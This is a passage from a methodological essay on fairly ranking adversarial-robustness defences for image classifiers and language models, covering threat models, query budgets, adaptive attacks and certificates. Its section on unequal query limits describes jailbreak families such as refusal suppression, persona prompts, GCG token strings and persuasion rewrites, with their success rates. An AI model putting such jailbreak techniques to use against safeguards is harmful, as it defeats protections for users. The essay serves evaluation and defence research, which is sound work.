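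The order of two defences, TRADES and RSE, can change between attacks that have the same access. TRADES leads RSE by 33 points when the attacker can use gradients, but RSE leads by 13 points under NES, a score-based attack. Dong and colleagues attribute this to RSE's random predictions, which make NES's estimates of the gradient useless. NATTACK, which has the same access and query limit as NES, learns a probability distribution around the image from which a random draw is likely to fool the classifier, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient. Under NATTACK, TRADES leads by 7 points. RSE's lead therefore came from a weakness in NES rather than from the attacker's access, and an evaluator who had run only NES would have mistaken it for an advantage against all score-based attackers.

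Dong and colleagues recommend that researchers publish curves across budgets instead of single figures. If one defence's curve is higher at every budget, the comparison doesn't depend on which budget the evaluator chooses, though it still depends on the attacks. If the curves cross, there is no overall winner until someone decides which budgets matter.

### Attackers that nobody can rank

Evaluators also choose what the attacker knows. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, show that attackers don't all fit on a scale from black-box to white-box. Results therefore can't always be ranked by how much the attacker knew.

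Each piece of an attacker's knowledge can be described as the output of an oracle, an imaginary device that the attacker can consult. One oracle dominates another if the attacker can use its output to efficiently work out everything the other would provide. A network's weights dominate its scores, because an attacker with the weights can run the network to get the scores. Scores dominate labels, because the predicted label is the class with the highest score. Labels don't dominate scores, because two networks can give an image the same label but different scores, and an attacker who sees only labels can't tell them apart.

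Attackers' levels of access form only a partial order, which means that some pairs can't be ranked from weaker to stronger. Suppose one attacker can query a network for its scores but doesn't know its architecture, and another knows the architecture but can't send queries. The second attacker can't work out the scores, because many networks with the same architecture give different scores. The first can't be sure of the architecture from a limited number of scores.

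This affects what readers can conclude from two papers with different threat models. Write R(f, K) for the worst-case accuracy of defence f against an attacker with knowledge K. If K₁ dominates K₂, then

R(f, K₁) ≤ R(f, K₂) for every defence f

because the better-informed attacker can do anything the other can. Now suppose defence f has a worst-case accuracy of 50% against an attacker with the weights, and g has 45% against an attacker with only the scores. With the weights, an attacker would hold g to 45% or less. With only the scores, an attacker would leave f with 50% or more. So f is better under both threat models, even though nobody tested the two defences under the same one.

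If the figures were reversed, with 45% for f and 50% for g, either defence could be better. If one attacker had the scores and the other had the architecture, no pair of figures between 0% and 100% would show which defence was better. The inference also requires true worst-case figures, but papers report upper bounds on them. Even in the favourable case, it could fail if the reported figure for f were far above the true one.

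Fenaux and Kerschbaum also grade an attacker's knowledge of the training data, the training method and the defence. For example, an attacker may know a defence's algorithm and parameters, only its algorithm, or only a list of defences that might be in place. An attacker who has the weights but no data is therefore not comparable with one who has the training data and method but no weights. The second attacker can use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute network and attacking that, hoping the adversarial images also fool the real one.

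Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey shows how easily comparisons between attacks can mislead when their average success rates come from different networks. On defended CIFAR-10 networks, one transfer attack succeeded 42.5% of the time on average (the paper misprints this as 47.52%), and two white-box attacks succeeded about 42% of the time. They suggest that transfer attacks might be less difficult than people had thought. But on the one network in the transfer test that used Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, the transfer attack caused errors on only 21.6% of images, and the network misclassified 12.9% without any attack. White-box attacks on networks trained that way usually cause errors on more than half of images.

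The value of one kind of information depends on what else the attacker has. Training data adds little for someone who already has the weights, but it can be essential for someone who has to build a substitute network. Attackers also differ in computing power. One with the weights and an hour of computing isn't stronger in every respect than one with only the model's output scores and a month of computing.

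### Unequal query limits

Luo and Han, for example, deliberately set different query budgets for different kinds of jailbreak. Attacks that prescribe a style of reply or give the model a persona get five queries to the target model for each harmful request. Attacks that add an optimised string of tokens get 15, attacks that disguise the request get 36, and attacks that use another language model to write prompts get 80.

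Comparing attacks across groups with different limits can rank them in the wrong order. Refusal suppression, which tells the model not to use the usual phrases of a refusal, succeeded on 49.5% of requests with five queries, averaged over six models. PAP, which rewrites the request using 40 persuasion techniques, succeeded on 51.5% with 80 queries. But simply repeating the request also succeeds more often with 80 queries than with five. Compared with repeating the request the same number of times, refusal suppression added about 27 percentage points and PAP only about 15. Luo and Han avoid this mistake by choosing the best attacks within each group.

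Their limits also count only queries to the target model. GCG, one of the attacks with a limit of 15, finds its string of tokens in advance on a model whose weights the attacker has. According to Nasr and colleagues, its standard settings use 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce about 20 tokens. A limit based on detection can reasonably leave this work out because it doesn't alert the target's owner, but a limit based on computation should include it.

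Unequal limits are less of a problem when comparing defences, because every defence faces the same attacks with the same limits. However, the limit chosen can still change which defence ranks higher. Suppose a fixed filter always lets the same 30% of harmful requests through and blocks the rest. Another defence makes random choices, so each attempt at any harmful request has an independent 5% chance of success. With n attempts per request, the attacker's success rate is 30% against the filter and 1 − 0.95ⁿ against the random defence. At five attempts, the random defence looks better because the attacker succeeds only 23% of the time. At seven, the two defences are about level, and at 80, the attacker succeeds against the random defence 98% of the time.

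### The complaint that defences face a stricter test

Giving the attacker more knowledge and compute makes a defence harder to publish. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field already rewards attacks too much. According to Zhang, an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and datasets, resist attackers who adapt to it, and keep the system useful and fast.

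Zhang measured the imbalance between attack and defence papers by classifying the papers cited in 16 systematisations of knowledge, which are surveys that organise a research area. The surveys cited 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 at security venues (189 to 90) and 1.12 at AI venues (332 to 297). The machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had slightly more defence papers than attack papers, while the computer-vision conference CVPR had 4.64 attack papers for every defence paper.

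The overall ratio of attacks to defences depends heavily on which surveys Zhang included. A survey of black-box attacks cited 172 attack papers and five defences, and a survey of certified robustness, which covers defences with mathematical proofs, cited 19 attacks and 162 defences. Adding up all 16 surveys without removing duplicates gives a ratio of 1.40, which drops to 1.10 without the black-box survey and rises to 1.92 without the certified one. That attacks outnumber defences is a steadier result than the size of the ratio, since 12 of the 16 surveys in Zhang's table cite more attacks than defences (11 according to the text). The ratio also depends on how papers are labelled. Zhang counts tools that help people evade facial recognition as attacks, although their users would probably call them protection.

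Even an exact ratio couldn't show that reviewers are stricter with defences. Researchers may write fewer defence papers, reviewers may reject more of them, or survey writers may cite fewer. Separating these explanations would require submission numbers and acceptance rates, which citations don't provide. The venues couldn't show stricter reviewing either, because researchers with a new attack may prefer to send it to a security conference. Zhang accepts that the data reflect how surveys present the field, and doesn't argue for equal numbers or less attack research.

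Another reply, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that the asymmetry between designer and attacker is part of what "robust" means. A designer who claims robustness on image x claims that the classifier is right for every x′ in S(x), so an attacker can refute the claim with a single x′ that the classifier gets wrong. More lenient reviewers wouldn't change this, and real attackers also need only one input that works.

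The reply covers only part of Zhang's complaint. A claim about every x′ in S(x) doesn't imply a claim about every dataset or every model, so a reviewer who demands those is asking for more than the designer promised. But attack papers also sometimes make general claims. If a paper presents an attack as a practical threat, success in one convenient setting isn't enough. Zhang's example is attacks that reconstruct training data, which work best when the model learns from one example at a time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found a similar weakness when they compared seven recent attack papers on ImageNet. Only one had results on defended networks that they could use.

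A designer can also make a claim easier to support by narrowing it. "No attacker with 80 queries and no access to the weights succeeds on more than 5% of these requests" is still a universal claim, and one successful method would refute it, but it covers far fewer attackers than a white-box claim does. Someone who prefers to measure the effort an attack takes can accept that as a useful result. Nasr and colleagues could too, provided that nobody lists the defence beside one tested against an attacker with the weights and a cluster of graphics processors.

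## What a fair comparison would require

A ranking of defences is reliable when the measured figures overstate each defence's true robustness by a small or about equal amount. Nobody can measure this amount directly, so an evaluator can only remove the known reasons for it to differ between defences and check that each attack works.

### One threat model

A fair comparison must test every defence on the same inputs, against an attacker with the same knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues reject comparisons between a defence against small changes to every pixel (the maximum norm) and one against changes to a limited number of pixel values (the ℓ₀ norm). The two defences' results cover different sets of permitted images, so the higher score doesn't identify the more robust defence. If the designers made claims about different limits, an evaluator can test both defences under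 both limits and publish a table for each limit.

The size of the limit also affects the ranking. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked the defences again under a different limit from the one RobustBench uses. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places under the Euclidean norm. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places under the maximum norm. The evaluator should therefore fix the main limit before seeing any results and also publish accuracy at other limits.

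Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a limit. Their Defense Optimality Index adds up, over all limits, how far a defence's accuracy falls below the best in the pool. This gives a single ranking, but it mixes results for changes too small to notice with results for changes that ruin the picture. According to Carlini and colleagues, noise of up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

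### An adaptive attack on every defence

A fair comparison requires someone to study each defence and build an attack for it. Among the eight graph networks that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested, GNNGuard fell from second place to seventh under such attacks.

Unequal effort can distort a ranking of defences, so the evaluator should record the hours, computing and strategies used to attack each one. If the evaluator spent an afternoon attacking the top defence and a month attacking the runner-up, readers have good reason to doubt the order. Hours alone can mislead, because some may go to rebuilding a defence before it can be attacked. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues. A defence whose designer withholds the code therefore faces a weaker attack for the same number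 of hours. A fair protocol would require working code and the trained network, and count hours only once the defence runs.

Who runs the attack also matters. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated older ones. Most published figures therefore came from people who were testing their own defences and hoped the attack would fail.

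### Every attack on every defence

A fair comparison would run every attack on every defence, because an attack built for one defence sometimes works better against a second defence than the attack built for that second defence. AutoDojo, which tailors prompt injections to each defence, did worse than a fixed template in some of its tests.

Nine defences with one adaptive attack each, plus the four attacks in AutoAttack, make 13 attacks, so running every attack on every defence takes 117 runs. Some attacks won't run on other defences because they rely on a component that only their target has. In those cases, the evaluator can at least test the other defences on the adversarial images made against the original target.

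A comparison table should list each earlier defence with the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it. If a defence's designers claimed 99% and a later attack reduced the figure to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want new papers to report 80%, because the original result was wrong.

### The worst result for each input

Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on a classifier with five test images. The table shows whether the classifier still gets each image right.

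| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy. But an attacker who has all three needs only one to work on a given image, and only image 5 is still classified correctly under all three.

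Suppose that on a second classifier, all three attacks succeed on images 1, 2 and 3 and fail on the other two. Its accuracy is 40% under each attack and under all three combined. An evaluator who reports each classifier's lowest accuracy under any single attack would put the first classifier ahead by 60% to 40%, while one who takes the worst result for each image would put the second ahead by 40% to 20%.

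In general, let c(x, a) be 1 if the classifier gets image x right under attack a, and 0 otherwise. For N images,

(1/N) · Σ over x of [ min over a of c(x, a) ] ≤ min over a of [ (1/N) · Σ over x of c(x, a) ]

An evaluation that uses several attacks should report the share of inputs the model classifies correctly under every attack, rather than its accuracy under the single most effective one. Carlini and colleagues note that the two figures are often very close in practice, which happens when one attack succeeds on nearly every input that any of the others does. An evaluator can't know this before running the attacks, and computing the first figure afterwards takes no extra runs.

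Evaluators need an extra precaution for defences that make random choices. Suppose such a defence misclassifies a harmless image on 5% of runs. If the evaluator tries 50 attacks that do nothing, the chance that at least one seems to succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Trying more attacks makes the defence look worse, even if none of them works. To avoid this, the evaluator can save each image that fools the defence, run the defence on it many more times, and count it only if it usually succeeds.

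### The cost in ordinary performance

A defence can gain robustness by getting more ordinary images wrong. Suppose defence A classifies 95% of ordinary images and 40% of attacked ones correctly, while B manages 85% and 55%. If a share q of all images comes from attackers, the error rates are

A: 0.05 · (1 − q) + 0.60 · q

B: 0.15 · (1 − q) + 0.45 · q

The two defences make equally many mistakes when attackers send 40% of the images, and B makes fewer only above that share. If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much damage as one on a clean image, B is better once attackers send more than about 6%. A table that shows only robust accuracy would rank B first in every case.

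A detector can also appear robust because it rejects almost everything. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how the results change as the detector becomes stricter. A simpler option is to set every detector to the same false-alarm rate. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* tested three detectors, each set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

### Checking that an attack works

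Following all these rules with a faulty attack still gives a faulty ranking. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues contains several tests that anyone can run:

- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step, and allowing larger changes should never make an attack less successful.
- With a large enough limit, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. An attacker who may move each pixel value by half the brightness range can turn any picture solid grey.
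- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, but some defences have needed a million.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks and random noise on nearly every image, as well as on average.
- If a defence makes random choices, the attack should succeed once the evaluator fixes those choices.
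- A newly invented attack should be able to break a defence that is already known to be weak.

Carlini and colleagues included each item on their list because it would have revealed flaws in several evaluations they knew of. They warn that the list is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defence could pass every test, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences then known, did not meet every recommendation.

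### Diagnosing a failed attack

The checklist can show that something is wrong without showing what to fix. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways a gradient attack can fail, with an automatic warning sign for each.

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the defence blocks the gradient | The gradient is zero or the computer returns an error | Substitute a smooth function (BPDA) |
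| The gradient is too noisy to follow | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many samples (EOT) |
| The software discards a success | An image along the way fooled the model, but the final one doesn't | Keep the best image found |
| The search stops too early | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
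| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
| The search is stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the changes | Use a different loss |

The third failure is a plain programming mistake, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

They tested the method on seven defences, using 100 test images for each. In the designers' own evaluations, or reconstructions of them, accuracy ranged from 32% to 95%. Each evaluation triggered at least one warning. After the suggested repairs, no defence kept more than 9% accuracy. An undefended network and an adversarially trained one, which the team had attacked properly from the start, triggered no warnings.

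The defence that kept 9% was k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), which still triggered two warnings after the repairs. The warnings were justified, since Tramèr and colleagues had found attacks that reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

The last warning sign may be too sensitive for ranking. Pintor and colleagues also tested six published robust networks with Auto-PGD, and an attack with no limit on the size of the change failed on at least two of ten images for every network, so they concluded that all six robustness figures were unreliable. But one was the network trained with extra unlabelled images, which has kept close to 60% accuracy under AutoAttack. A search that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within a small limit, so this warning is a reason to try another loss rather than to dismiss the figure.

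Nobody has automated the last two remedies, which are the ones that require understanding the defence. A stronger attack may still exist even if no warning appears. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

### Planting adversarial examples

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes a more demanding check, which tests whether an evaluation's attack can find planted adversarial examples. Other researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defences in the study, and the original evaluations of nine of those 11 failed the test. The evaluations of the two unbroken defences also failed, and the paper then breaks both defences.

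One of the two newly broken defences was a detector, so the team had to run the test twice. The attack must find a planted image that the detector accepts in the first version and one that it rejects in the second. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but should not pass both. The designers' attack found 26% of the planted images in one version and 63% in the other. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector found 99%, and it reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

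The test needs the right level of difficulty. If the planted images are too easy to find, any attack will pass, and if they are too hard to find, a good attack may fail. The study therefore compares each attack with random guessing, using about as many guesses as the attack makes queries. For one flawed evaluation that passed, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so passing was very weak evidence that the attack was good.

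The test can also distinguish stronger attacks from weaker ones. On one defence, ordinary PGD left 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD left 8.16%, and the FAB attack left 0.71%. As the team made the planted images harder to find, the two PGD attacks began to miss them, while FAB still found them all. An evaluator could run the test on every defence in a table and leave out any defence whose attack fails it.

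### Comparing attacks fairly

Choosing good attacks requires comparing attacks fairly, which is also difficult. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why results from different attack papers can seldom be compared: researchers use different networks and measures, rely on rewritten code that nobody has checked against the original, and allow different amounts of computation.

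Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) designed *AttackBench* to remove these differences. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, then ran only the more promising ones on four ImageNet networks. Every attack got the same images and at most 2,000 queries per image, with each run of the network and each gradient computation counted as one query. The software also kept the best image each attack had found, even if the attack's own code would have discarded it.

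To score an attack a on one network, let ρₐ(ε) be the accuracy it leaves when changes may be as large as ε. The area under this curve up to some large limit ε₀ is

A(a) = ∫ from 0 to ε₀ of ρₐ(ε) dε

A better attack has a smaller area. Let a* be an imaginary attack that always returns the smallest successful change found by any attack in the benchmark, and let ρ(0) be the accuracy on unaltered images. The attack's optimality is

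ξ(a) = [ ρ(0) · ε₀ − A(a) ] / [ ρ(0) · ε₀ − A(a*) ]

An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the best known result on every image scores 1. For example, if ρ(0) is 90% and ε₀ is 10, their product is 9. An attack with an area of 4.5, when the best possible area is 3.6, scores (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3.6), or about 83%. The overall score is the average over all the networks.

No attack scored 100% overall, so even the best missed something that another found. For the maximum norm on CIFAR-10, two versions of Auto-PGD led with 97.6% and 97.5%. These results support AutoAttack's reliance on Auto-PGD and its use of several attacks together.

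The same attack could score very differently depending on which implementation the team ran. With a limit on the sum of all changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in the ART library, which by default restarted the search five times instead of once and so used up the allowed queries. On ImageNet under the maximum norm, one library's version scored 97% and the original 39.1% because their default losses differed. A paper that says only "we used Auto-PGD" therefore omits implementation details that can matter more than the choice of attack.

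AttackBench's average can hide the error that matters most when ranking defences. An attack that scores 100% on four networks and 85% on a fifth averages 97%, but it will make the fifth look more robust than it is. Evaluators therefore need a separate score for each network. The scores are also relative to the attacks in the benchmark, so if all of them miss the same adversarial images, the best attack will still score close to 100%.

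Scionis and colleagues built on this work by choosing combinations of attacks and dividing a fixed number of queries among them. They tested the combinations on 13 defences that had played no part in the selection. With a limit on Euclidean length, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 using 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under the maximum norm, they matched or beat it on up to ten. An evaluator who uses more queries gets a tighter estimate, though the attacks are still fixed.

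### When an ordering is proven

In one situation, the order of two defences doesn't depend on anyone's skill. An attack gives an upper bound U on a defence's worst-case accuracy, and a mathematical proof, called a certificate, can give a lower bound L. If the certified figure for defence f is higher than the attacked figure for defence g, then

R(f) ≥ L(f) > U(g) ≥ R(g)

and f is more robust than g on those test inputs. A better attack on g could only widen the difference, and no attack on f could bring it below L(f). The evaluator needs neither equal effort nor an adaptive attack. The two bounds only have to refer to the same threat model and the same images, and the attack on g must have stayed within the limits.

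Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on a handwritten-digit network whose accuracy is certified to stay at or above 93.32% under any attack within a set limit. Any other network that an attack has pushed below 93.32% on the same images, within the same limit, is certainly less robust.

Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, is a common way to get certificates for larger networks. If the image moves slightly, its noisy copies still overlap heavily with the old ones, so a clear winner can't suddenly lose. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class gets a share p of the copies, where p is more than half. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

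r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.5 and p at 90%, r is about 0.64. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

This radius is small compared with the changes attackers may make on the usual leaderboard. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness levels gives a change of Euclidean length (8/255) · √3072, or about 1.74. With σ at 0.5, the radius would cover every such change only if the winning class received about 99.97% of the noisy copies. More noise would increase the radius for a given p but also make the images harder to classify.

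Certificates rarely settle a comparison between good defences. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most proof methods worked only on networks designed for them, and that the best uncertified defences often had far higher estimated robustness. In 2022, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* reported that certified defences still trailed adversarial training. Suppose one defence has a certified accuracy of 30% and an accuracy under attack of 45%, while another has no certificate and an accuracy under attack of 55%. The true robust accuracy of the first lies between 30% and 45%, and that of the second between 0% and 55%, so either could be better. The certificate proves only that the first defence is more robust than any defence whose accuracy under attack is below 30%.

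A proof that a defence works on the test images does not guarantee that it works on new ones. Extending the ranking to other images requires a large enough test sample, as with any measured accuracy.

### What carries over to language models

Most of the rules for comparing defences also work for language models. An evaluator can give every attacker the same access and number of queries, have someone attack each defence, and run every attack on every defence. Models that a company updates without notice are harder to test, because every run must finish before the next update. The evaluator can also measure any loss in ordinary performance by counting how many harmless requests the defended model refuses and how many normal tasks it completes.

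Taking the worst result for each input also applies here, but the judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and an attacker makes 80 attempts at each request. If the mistakes are independent, the judge will report at least one success on about 80% of requests, even if the model never produces anything harmful. A person or a stricter judge should therefore check the replies that count as successes.

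Some of the checks on attacks need only small changes. More queries should lead to more successes, an attack should work on an undefended model, and an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. The white-box attacks in Hong and colleagues' platform failed the last check on Qwen3-8B.

AttackBench's score needs a measure of how far the attacker has changed the input, and there is no agreed measure for text. A tester could instead compare attacks by plotting their success against the number of queries they make. Planting adversarial examples is harder to adapt to text. A tester could train a model to misbehave when it reads a secret phrase, but even a good attack might never find an arbitrary phrase, and an easily found phrase would test very little. There is no established way to set this difficulty for text, although there is one for images.

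There is no general equivalent of a certificate for an attacker who can write anything. The closest substitute is a system such as CaMeL, which restricts what an agent can do. Its designers can argue from those restrictions that the agent will never carry out certain injected instructions, however they are worded. Even if the restrictions are correct, that argument doesn't cover a user who asks the model for harmful text.
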